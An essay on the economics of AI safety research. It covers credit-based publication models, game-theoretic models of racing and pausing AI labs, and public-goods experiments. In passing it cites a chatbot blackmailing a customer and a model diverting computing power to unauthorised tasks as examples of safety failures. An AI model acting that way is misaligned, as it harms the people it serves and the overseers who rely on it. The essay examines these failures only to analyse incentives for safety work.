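Heesen proves that if scientists want only to maximise their expected credit, all of them publish every stage as soon as they finish it, provided that later stages never earn more credit per unit of expected working time than earlier ones. No other pattern of behaviour is then stable, and a scientist who withholds a result lowers their own expected credit. Scientists who occasionally switch between publishing and withholding, and keep the change if it earns them more credit, would also learn to publish.

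To illustrate the condition, suppose two equally able scientists are working on two equally difficult stages, each worth 16 units of credit. A scientist who finishes the first stage and publishes gets 16 immediately and has an even chance at the other 16, for an expected total of 24. A scientist who withholds the result has an even chance of finishing the second stage before the other finishes the first, and then gets all 32. Otherwise, the other scientist finishes and publishes the first stage, and the two compete equally for the second, which is worth 8 to each on average. The expected credit from withholding is therefore 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 8 = 20, so the scientist publishes.

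Now suppose that the first stage is worth 4 and the second 28. Publishing brings 4 + 14 = 18, while withholding brings 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 14 = 23. In this symmetrical case, scientists withhold once the last stage is worth more than twice the first. Making the last stage easier also encourages withholding. Heesen gives an example in which both stages are worth 16 but scientists complete the second three times as fast. A scientist whose competitor publishes expects 16 from publishing and 17 from withholding, so both withhold.

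Scientists who publish a finding can lose a larger prize as a result. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one. According to Heesen, they seem to have lost the race to build the first working laser partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

### How well the models fit AI firms

Heesen's condition probably fails for AI development as a whole. A firm earns most of its money when it sells a finished system, so the last stages bring far more than their share of the reward. Some writers on AI safety who have applied both models agree, and think Strevens's model describes AI firms better. They propose a narrower contract under which developers share all safety-relevant information and nothing else. They argue that safety information is unlikely to change who wins the race, so any firm that cares about safety should be willing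 to sign.

That proposal depends less on Strevens's theorem than it may appear. In his model, sharing is worthwhile because it makes the discovery more likely. Safety findings would not necessarily bring a firm closer to a more capable system, so its reason to sign must be that it faces the shared hazard or can use the findings it receives. Firms may also disagree about the odds. A company's leaders may be overconfident that they are ahead and therefore expect to give more than they receive. A safety-only contract also needs someone to decide what counts as safety information, and a similar difficulty led Strevens to prefer sharing everything.

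Heesen's model may fit safety research better than AI development as a whole. A study of deception in language models can end in a paper, with no product stage to follow. The researchers get credit in their field when the paper appears, and a company that never let them publish would struggle to recruit others like them. His condition may therefore hold for the researchers even when it fails for their employer. But a later paper that Heesen co-wrote, *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist* (2023), argues that commercial research is distinct from academic research and often epistemically inferior to it.

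Neither model covers the sharing of minor details very well. Strevens objects that scientists who publish for credit will still withhold raw data and experimental methods that no journal would print. Heesen agrees that scientists share such material much less, and says the remedy is to give credit for it. An AI company might similarly publish a safety method without the engineering details that a competitor needs to use it.

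### Who gets the blame for a failure

Some writers on AI safety expect firms to share safety findings more readily than capability findings, because customers react differently to the two kinds of failure. If one company's chatbot can't solve a problem, a competitor can show that its own chatbot can, and the customer switches. If a chatbot blackmails a customer, the competitor can't easily prove that its own is safer, because such failures are rare. The customer may then avoid AI altogether. A capability failure is also easier to recover from, because the customer can try another product after a wrong answer but not after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

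Publishing a safety finding removes a large shared hazard and loses the firm little business, while publishing a capability finding does the reverse. But even firms that share their findings freely could produce too few of them, because each firm gets only part of the benefit of a healthier industry.

Anthropic acknowledged this shared risk in a filing quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not responsible. Companies list many remote possibilities in such filings, so the warning doesn't show how much the risk influences what Anthropic publishes.

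The main objection is that some safety work gives a firm a visible advantage. A model that refuses a harmless request is no more useful to a customer than one that can't carry it out, and a competitor can easily demonstrate that its own model does better. More accurate refusals therefore help sell a model, much as a capability improvement does. Defenders of the original argument reply that most safety research is no longer about refusals. Even so, Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and a company that does this could lose some of its advantage when its competitors become safer.

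A firm may lose less by publishing findings about catastrophic risk than findings about everyday failures. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* argued that business customers would pay to avoid everyday failures but would hardly care how much their supplier adds to the risk of human extinction, because everyone bears that risk whether or not they are customers. A customer who did care should value the supplier's published research as well as its private precautions. The author replied that the two kinds of risk overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may also be a warning of something much worse.

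Regulation can affect whether a firm publishes its safety findings. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive edge. These companies must demonstrate safety before they can put their cars on the road, so a safety finding can determine which company gets to market first. If governments imposed a similar requirement on AI models, companies would have more reason to invest in safety but also more reason to keep their findings private.

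### Findings that also raise capabilities

Many findings advance both safety and capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also made language models useful as chatbots, which brought AI companies profits and led to more capability research. Work on scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, may have similar effects.

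Publishing a finding of this kind loses the firm more business, and it can reduce the hazard less. Suppose the method for detecting concealment also makes models more capable, so the firm would lose $6 million to each competitor. Each competitor's risk of disaster falls by 0.1 percentage points from the safety benefit but rises by 0.05 points because its systems become more powerful. The firm would now gain only $3 million from the lower hazard and lose $5 million overall, so it withholds the method, even though the public would have gained $20 million from publication.

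If the added capability instead raised each competitor's risk by 0.15 points, publication would make a disaster more likely and cost the public $20 million. The firm would still withhold the method, because it would lose $11 million by publishing. Outsiders who know only that a company kept a finding secret therefore can't tell whether it protected the public or only its own sales. Companies do keep some safety research internal, and both explanations are plausible.

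A firm may have other public-interest reasons to keep its findings secret. Details of a successful attack on a released model's safeguards could help criminals, and preliminary results might cause false alarm. Some researchers worry that models trained on text about misbehaving AI will be more likely to misbehave.

Gan models a race in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier. Gan's result concerns the speed of the race, not the supply of safety knowledge.

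### Sharing with a group instead of with everyone

A firm that loses by publishing may still gain from a private exchange. In the earlier case where competitors sell closer substitutes, publication costs the firm $2 million overall. Suppose the firm instead gives the method to one competitor in exchange for a finding worth $5 million. It gains $3 million from the lower hazard and $5 million from the exchange, loses $6 million of business and spends $1 million on documentation, leaving it $1 million ahead. It gets no public credit, but its return is certain rather than hoped for.

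Selling a finding outright would be harder, because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it and has little reason to pay after seeing it. Firms that expect to keep exchanging findings can avoid this problem by excluding any firm that gives nothing useful back. The hazard at the third firm remains, though, because that firm doesn't receive the method.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that leading developers collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. A private channel could make this easier for companies that fear bad publicity, since they could warn one another about a dangerous flaw without telling customers. For findings that also raise capabilities, commenters on *On closed-door AI safety research* suggest a trusted intermediary to decide which details are safe to pass on. The intermediary would need enough expertise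 to separate the safety benefit from the capability benefit, and separating them may be impossible for something like RLHF.

Selective disclosure can also mean showing a finding to people who check it but don't compete with the firm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder. At the most open level, researchers release their code, their evaluation procedure and, where the law allows, their data. At a more restricted level, they give model weights, prompts or test records only to vetted researchers trying to replicate the work. At the most restricted level, they register that a finding exists and why they are withholding it, then release the material once the risks have fallen.

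Vetted replication lets a firm earn credit for a reliable result without losing much business, but its competitors can't use the method, so their systems become no safer. Registration gives away even less, although it could tell outside researchers that someone has already done the work. Galileo did something similar in 1610, when he announced his observation of Saturn as an anagram. Heesen recounts that this established Galileo had been first without helping his rivals.

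## Models of AI companies in a continuing race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the proposal. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Although the proposal calls for restraint rather than more research, restraint affects the value of safety research to a firm, and several recent models of AI competition show how.

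### A rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Firm *i*'s capability, *A*ᵢ, is its starting level plus its progress since then. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. *D* is how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

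- The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, is 0 when *D* is 0 or less. Above the threshold it is λ₀ + φ(*D*), where φ starts at 0 and never falls as *D* grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α greater than β and both positive. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it.

A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

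The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose two equally capable firms start at the threshold and discount future profits at rate *r*. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β but they face the hazard λ, so each firm is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit. If both advance at speed *g*, called pacing in the model, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, and each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β).

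A firm whose rival will race regardless makes a different comparison. If it is ahead, it can remove the hazard for a while by slowing to speed *g*, until the rival catches up. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing down sacrifices (1 − *g*)α of its own profit growth, which is more than the two firms would each give up by slowing together. This gives three regions:

| Hazard | Equilibrium |
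|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

For example, if α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.3 and the hazard is 0.12 a year, the outcome depends on how fast safety progresses.

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.12 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Only racing |
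| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Only pacing |

At *g* = 0.5, each firm is worth 5 times its annual profit if both pace and 4.55 times if both race. They may race anyway, because neither can make the other pace by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the firm would do better by slowing down than by racing.

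Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less speed to stay safe. A lower hazard favours racing, which would be the only equilibrium if the hazard at *g* = 0.5 fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Safety research could therefore encourage restraint if it raises the threshold faster by letting firms safely build more capable systems, but it could discourage restraint if it only makes an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster.

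When the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Patience then favours pacing too, because the greatest dangers of a race come later. If the hazard is proportional to the distance, racing can persist even when *g* is close to 1, because racing firms then move away from the threshold slowly, so the danger also builds up slowly.

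Firms could also use a trigger strategy and race forever once either of them departs from the agreed pace. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm, which gives the same lower cutoff as before. When the hazard is below this cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts on the threshold is a race. The folk theorem offers no cooperative alternative here, because no other outcome gives the two firms a higher combined profit than racing. Cooperation between firms may also be unsafe for everyone else, because for some parameter values both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing.

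### Hidden capabilities

These results assume that each firm always knows how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only at deployment, and the model produces profit and risk only from then on. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead if both race afterwards.

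With a constant hazard, secret racing is worth

1/*a* − *e*^(−*aL*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ applies while the rival is still pacing and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ applies once the rival races too. In the example with *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.12, this reaches 5, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 13 months. With a longer lag, each firm would do better to race in secret, and pacing collapses. At a hazard of 0.15, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 3.1 years, and from 0.20 they can sustain it with any lag. If the hazard is below 0.10, no lag is short enough.

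Firms may thus benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment. The paper suggests using an outside evaluator that works inside the company, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluator could give rivals the information about a model's capabilities that they need for restraint, without revealing how the company built it.

### Stopping when the rival might not

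In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop AI at full speed until they stop for good. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they keep their profits without further risk. The paper starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

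If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither develops past the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If detection is delayed, the firm that stops first falls behind and the risk of disaster continues until its rival notices.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at β = 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is 1, which is equivalent to a 63 percent chance of disaster per year if the rates are annual. Racing forever is an equilibrium if firms detect a stop at a rate below

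*r*α/(λ − α + β) = 0.1 × 0.5/0.75 = 1/15,

or if detection takes more than 15 years on average. With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example eventually ends in a stop. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may continue for a while beyond the point where they should have stopped.

Distrust makes the problem worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. The table shows the payoffs for four plans, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and given in multiples of current annual profit.

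| Plan | Detection takes 4 years | Detection takes 1 year | Detection takes 5 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop now, when a rational rival also stops now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof, when a rational rival stops now | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| Stop first, when a rational rival stops on noticing | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Race forever against a rival that also does | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

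When a firm takes four years to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping at an agreed time is better than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can stop together. They can also end up racing forever, because neither wants to stop first. When detection takes one year, the wait is short enough that each firm does better to keep developing until it sees that the other has stopped, so they can no longer agree to stop together. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so racing forever becomes the only equilibrium. When detection takes five months, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival will follow quickly. But the chance that two rational firms both race forever can still be as high as 75 percent, and even instant detection lowers this limit only to 30 percent.

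The firm that waits is free-riding on its rival's restraint. In the repeated contribution game, faster detection always helped because it brought punishment forward. Here, a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm because it also lets a firm easily check whether its rival has shown restraint first. A little trust can be enough in this example because the hazard is high, so the percentages don't indicate how much trust AI companies would need.

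Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists after firms stop, for example because existing systems remain dangerous. Stopping then prevents only a further increase in the hazard. A firm stops if its profit growth from continuing is at most the hazard's yearly increase divided by *r* + λ, where λ is the current hazard. Suppose the hazard is rising by 0.05 a year and *r* is 0.1. A firm that could raise its profit by 20 percent a year stops when the hazard is 0.1, since 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, but continues when it is 0.4, since 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. Firms that already face a high risk have less to lose, so in this case a higher hazard prolongs the race.

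### What drives the speed of a race

Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research. A lab that finishes earlier receives its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's profits.

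Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also means more months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. If *N* labs race, they settle where

*V* = *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The terms on the right are three reasons for speed:

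- *r* is the monthly discount rate. Profits are worth more when they arrive sooner.
- (*N* − 1)*r* is the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up alone adds only 1/*N* as much hazard as all the labs would by speeding up together, but it gets the full benefit of earlier profits. It ignores the damage to the other labs' prospects.
- κ(*N* − 1)π is the contest. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

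If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs' combined profit would be highest where *V* = *r*. The labs would all finish at the same time, so none could win the prize by being faster.

Gan's calibration has three labs, with *r* at 0.25 percent a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times what labs would require under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 points of that threshold, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

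| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

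Capabilities keep advancing under the common rule, even with almost no computing power for research, because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

The figures in the racing row are mostly assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that racing labs spend 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to explain a race that fast, and how much slower the same labs would go under a common rule. It doesn't predict how fast labs will go.

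The relative importance of the contest is also uncertain. The contest and the hazard externality strengthen each other, so the effect of removing the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe.

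A lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one lab adopts the common-rule share of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

### Racing faster when safety improves

In Gan's model, labs race faster when they all devote a larger share to safety, and also when safety research has a higher yield (more knowledge produced each month). If the yield were 25 percent higher and labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields Gan tries, racing faster cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

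This resembles crowding out, except that Gan's labs can't reduce their safety share, so they respond by developing capabilities faster. If both responses occurred, each would cancel part of a grant's benefit. Suppose a grant would cut risk by 12 percentage points if firms did not react. If firms withdrew enough safety research to cancel half of that reduction, and faster capabilities development offset 30 percent of the rest, risk would fall by only 4.2 points.

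Most of the safety gain remains in Gan's calibration despite the offset, so the offset is a reason to combine research with limits on speed rather than to stop funding research. The size of the offset depends on the assumed technology. When Gan makes safety research a quarter less productive than in the baseline, labs race at the highest speed the model allows. At half the baseline productivity, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all labs choose the same speed.

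### Publishing every capability finding

If every lab in Gan's model publishes its capability findings immediately, they share one frontier, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Immediate publication also removes the hazard externality. When one of three labs does more research, it moves the shared frontier a third as far as all three would together, so the extra risk and the benefit of finishing sooner are both a third as large. The lab therefore weighs risk against benefit in the same proportion as the whole industry would. It has no reason to race, and total capability research falls to the common-rule level.

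Publishing only safety findings would not have this effect, because each lab would keep its own frontier and have the same prize to win. Gan doesn't model whether labs would agree to publish. Each would have a strong reason not to, since a lab that kept its best findings private could get ahead again. Publication delays would restore some of the competition, and foreign competitors could also use the findings. Gan models the hazard as misalignment, so the result omits harm from people who misuse what the labs publish.

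The shared frontier makes capability research a public good. In Gan's model, labs bear no extra cost for contributing to it. If they did, each would also want to leave that cost to the others. This free-riding would slow capabilities further, so the same incentive that holds back safety research could make a race less dangerous.

Some of Gan's other simplifications limit what the model can show about repeated interaction. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down in return for a rival's restraint or punish a rival that speeds up. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during the period and harm to people outside the industry. Computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the labs do and does not speed up safety research. The calibration fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below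 about 12 percent, because no value of κ then leads labs to choose the assumed 50 percent.

### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, adding competitors speeds up the race. Two labs would use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research, three would use 50 percent, and four would use 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. These figures assume that each lab accounts for a smaller share of the industry's hazard as the number of labs grows. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may use less computing power for capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

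*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In Gan's model, each additional lab has its own computing power, whereas this model can divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. When more firms share the pool, they shift resources from safety to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

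Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk. The effect on risk reverses at the critical market size above which firms race at an expected loss. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then afford to pursue both safety and speed. Limits on computing power therefore do not always help. If a firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals speed up after a small act of restraint by another lab when the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value.

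Adding firms can therefore have opposite effects on research and restraint. More firms made cooperation easier in the contribution game if each gained as much as before from a finding, but here they make the race more dangerous. A policy that brought in more developers to share the cost of safety research could lose some of its benefit because development would speed up.

### Races in which firms imitate success

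Unlike the firms in the models so far, which calculate their best plan, firms in evolutionary models copy whatever has worked for others. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who compete to finish a given number of steps and win a large prize. At each step a developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move *s* times as fast but risk losing everything in a disaster. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some reciprocate by taking them in the first round and then copying their competitor's previous choice.

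Reciprocity fails when the prize is close, because a reciprocator that meets an unsafe competitor falls far enough behind in the first round to lose the race. When the prize is so distant that the smaller benefits along the way matter more, a bad first round does little harm and reciprocity works. Reciprocity is especially useful when monitoring is weak. If outsiders often catch unsafe developers, always taking precautions is better.

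When the prize is near, a short calculation gives the critical levels of risk. Suppose two developers compete and ignore everything but the prize. Let *p* be the probability that an unsafe winner suffers a disaster.

1. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast, so over the same time each expects (1 − *p*)*s*/2. Developers as a group do better with precautions if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
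2. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, which wins the whole prize and expects (1 − *p*)*s*.
3. Against a competitor equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer expects 1/4 and an unsafe one expects 3(1 − *p*)*s*/4. Being safe pays better only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk levels are 33 and 78 percent. Between these levels, developers would be better off if all took precautions, but imitation leads most to skip them. The simulated population spends 81 percent of the time in the unsafe state at a risk of 75 percent, but almost none at 90 percent. With more than two competitors, unsafe behaviour prevails over a wider range of risks. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues regard speed as the better outcome, but they count only the developers' payoffs, and including harm to the public would lower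 that level.

Han and colleagues infer that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could speed up the race and reduce precautions. This fits the repeated-game result that cooperation weakens when the end of the game is near, although the developers in their model imitate one another instead of looking ahead. If leading companies now believe that AGI is only a few years away, evidence of cooperation from slower periods may be a poor guide to what they will do.

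Commitments with penalties can replace reciprocity in a short race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both join. A developer that then breaks its promise loses speed, while one that never promised faces no penalty. Some developers take precautions only when their competitor has also committed, as with the conditional research pledges described earlier. The arrangement improves safety more than punishment alone when imitation would otherwise lead to too much risk, and it leaves developers free to move quickly when the risk is low. To impose the penalty, someone must detect the violation and be able to slow the violator down, so a pledge without enforcement wouldn't have this effect.

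*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) studies whether AI researchers follow ethical guidelines. Researchers work in groups, and each one who follows the guidelines gives up a fraction *c* of what they have. If too few members follow them, everyone in the group faces a perceived risk *r* of losing a fraction *m*. A researcher who cares only about their own payoff will therefore comply only if their decision could bring the group up to the required number and *rm* is greater than *c*. For instance, a 50 percent risk of losing 40 percent is an expected loss of 20 percent, enough to justify giving up 10 percent. If the perceived risk is only 20 percent, the expected loss is 8 percent and complying isn't worthwhile.

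In their simulations, compliance is more likely when groups are small, costs are low and the perceived risk of failure is high. A safety agreement would therefore have a better chance among a few leading labs than across the whole field. However, the researchers in this model either comply or don't, and none makes compliance depend on what others did before, so the model can't show whether reciprocity would help. Most guidelines also concern safety effort more than the production of new knowledge.

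### Restraint and the demand for safety research

None of these models directly shows who would pay for safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever firms spend, and Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed. The firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* choose how much to spend on safety, but spending more slows them down, so they are choosing their own safety effort and restraint, not whether to fund findings that competitors could use.

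A small extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how restraint affects the value of safety research to firms. Suppose a one-off research programme could raise the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6, with the other values as before and a constant hazard of 0.12. If the two firms are pacing, faster safety progress lets both develop faster without danger, and each firm's value rises from 5 to 5.56 times its annual profit. If they are racing, each is worth 4.55 times its annual profit with or without the programme, because both are above the threshold in either case and face the same hazard. A racing firm would therefore pay nothing for the programme. It would pay something if the hazard grew with distance from the threshold, but pacing firms have a more direct commercial reason to want safety research, because safety progress limits how fast they can develop without danger.

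Restraint doesn't stop the firms from free-riding. If the programme cost 0.8 times a firm's annual profit, neither pacing firm would fund it alone, because each would gain only 0.56, although together they would gain 1.11. They could agree to pay 0.4 each and to race if either refused. A firm would be worth 5.16 after paying its share, compared with 4.55 if it refused and set off a race, so the threat would be enough to make both pay. But if a firm refused anyway, carrying out the threat would expose everyone to a disaster. Withholding research findings from that firm would be a much safer punishment.

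## Experiments with repeated contribution games

A threat to stop contributing, or to withhold findings from one firm, works only if people carry it out and others expect them to. Economists have tested both conditions in the laboratory for decades. In the standard experiment, each member of a group receives tokens every round and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions, divides the result equally and pays everyone in cash. As in the three-firm game, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the group.

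### Groups that know when the game ends

In most of these experiments, participants know how many rounds they will play, often ten. Selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would never contribute. Real groups typically begin by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less as the game goes on.

Contributions depend on the marginal per capita return. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten over ten rounds, with a return of either 0.3 or 0.75 per token. At 0.75, groups of both sizes contributed more than half of their tokens. At 0.3, they contributed much less, and the groups of ten contributed more than the groups of four. Larger groups therefore did not free-ride more when each person's return stayed the same. This agrees with the repeated-game result that additional firms make cooperation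 easier if a finding remains equally useful to each of them.

The decline seems to come from how people respond to one another. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About 30 percent were free-riders, who would contribute nothing whatever the others did. About half were conditional cooperators, who would contribute more if the others did. A meta-analysis of later studies, cited in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), puts free-riders at 19.2 percent and conditional cooperators at 61.3 percent.

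A single free-rider can be enough to end cooperation in a group like this. Suppose three conditional cooperators each contribute 10 tokens in the first round and a fourth person contributes nothing. Each cooperator sees that the others contributed 6.7 on average and matches that in the second round. They each contribute 4.4 in the third round, 3.0 in the fourth, and only about 0.3 by the tenth. None of the three wanted to free-ride, and they would have stayed at 10 if they had matched only one another, but each could respond to the fourth person only by contributing less to everyone.

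Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated games and classified 21.4 percent of participants as "Switchers", who often move between cooperating and defecting. The classification comes from a statistical model, so the figure depends on the model's assumptions. But if many people who defect return to cooperating on their own, a group that ends cooperation after one missed contribution will often do so unnecessarily. The short suspensions discussed earlier would suit Switchers better than a permanent end to contributions.

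Some contributions may come from misunderstanding the game. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (Mellacher, 2020) cites a 1995 experiment by Andreoni in which 75 percent of participants cooperated on average, about half of them out of kindness and half out of confusion. AI companies probably understand that research costs them money, but people who understand the incentive to free-ride may still contribute. Mellacher taught his economics students that a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, then offered each of them one course point to keep or invest. In his two classes in 2019, with 59 players in total, 67 to 76 percent invested it. They played only once and for very little, so the result doesn't show that they would keep contributing.

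### Paying to punish a free-rider

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let participants penalize one person without withholding contributions from the whole group. The 112 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. They played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which they could pay to reduce someone else's earnings after seeing one another's contributions. Groups that stayed together contributed about 38 percent of their tokens without punishment and 85 percent with it. When the groups changed every round, contributions were about 19 percent without punishment and 58 percent with it.

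Participants in the changing groups punished people they would not meet again in the same group, at a cost to themselves. The usual theory predicts that selfish players would leave this cost to others. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) call people who leave punishment to others second-order free-riders, and note that researchers widely regard them as one of the main obstacles to stable punishment. The experiment suggests that enough people enjoy punishing free-riders, or feel obliged to, for the threat of punishment to work.

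An AI company can't legally confiscate a competitor's earnings as punishment for publishing too little. The closest alternative is to withhold findings from that competitor, which, like confiscation, affects only one firm. Fehr and Gächter's results favour such targeted responses over a general halt to research, although their participants knew exactly what each person had contributed.

### Games with an uncertain end

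Firms rarely know which round will be the last. Experimenters reproduce this uncertainty by randomly deciding after each round whether the game continues, so the probability of another round serves as the discount factor. If that probability is 90 percent, the game lasts ten rounds on average.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game in which each player can cooperate or defect. The data cover 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In each session, participants played several repeated games in a row under the same rules, so they could learn from experience. The table gives the estimated percentage who cooperated in the opening round. The payoffs are equivalent to those of a contribution game between two firms in which each unit contributed returns 0.75 to each firm.

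| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
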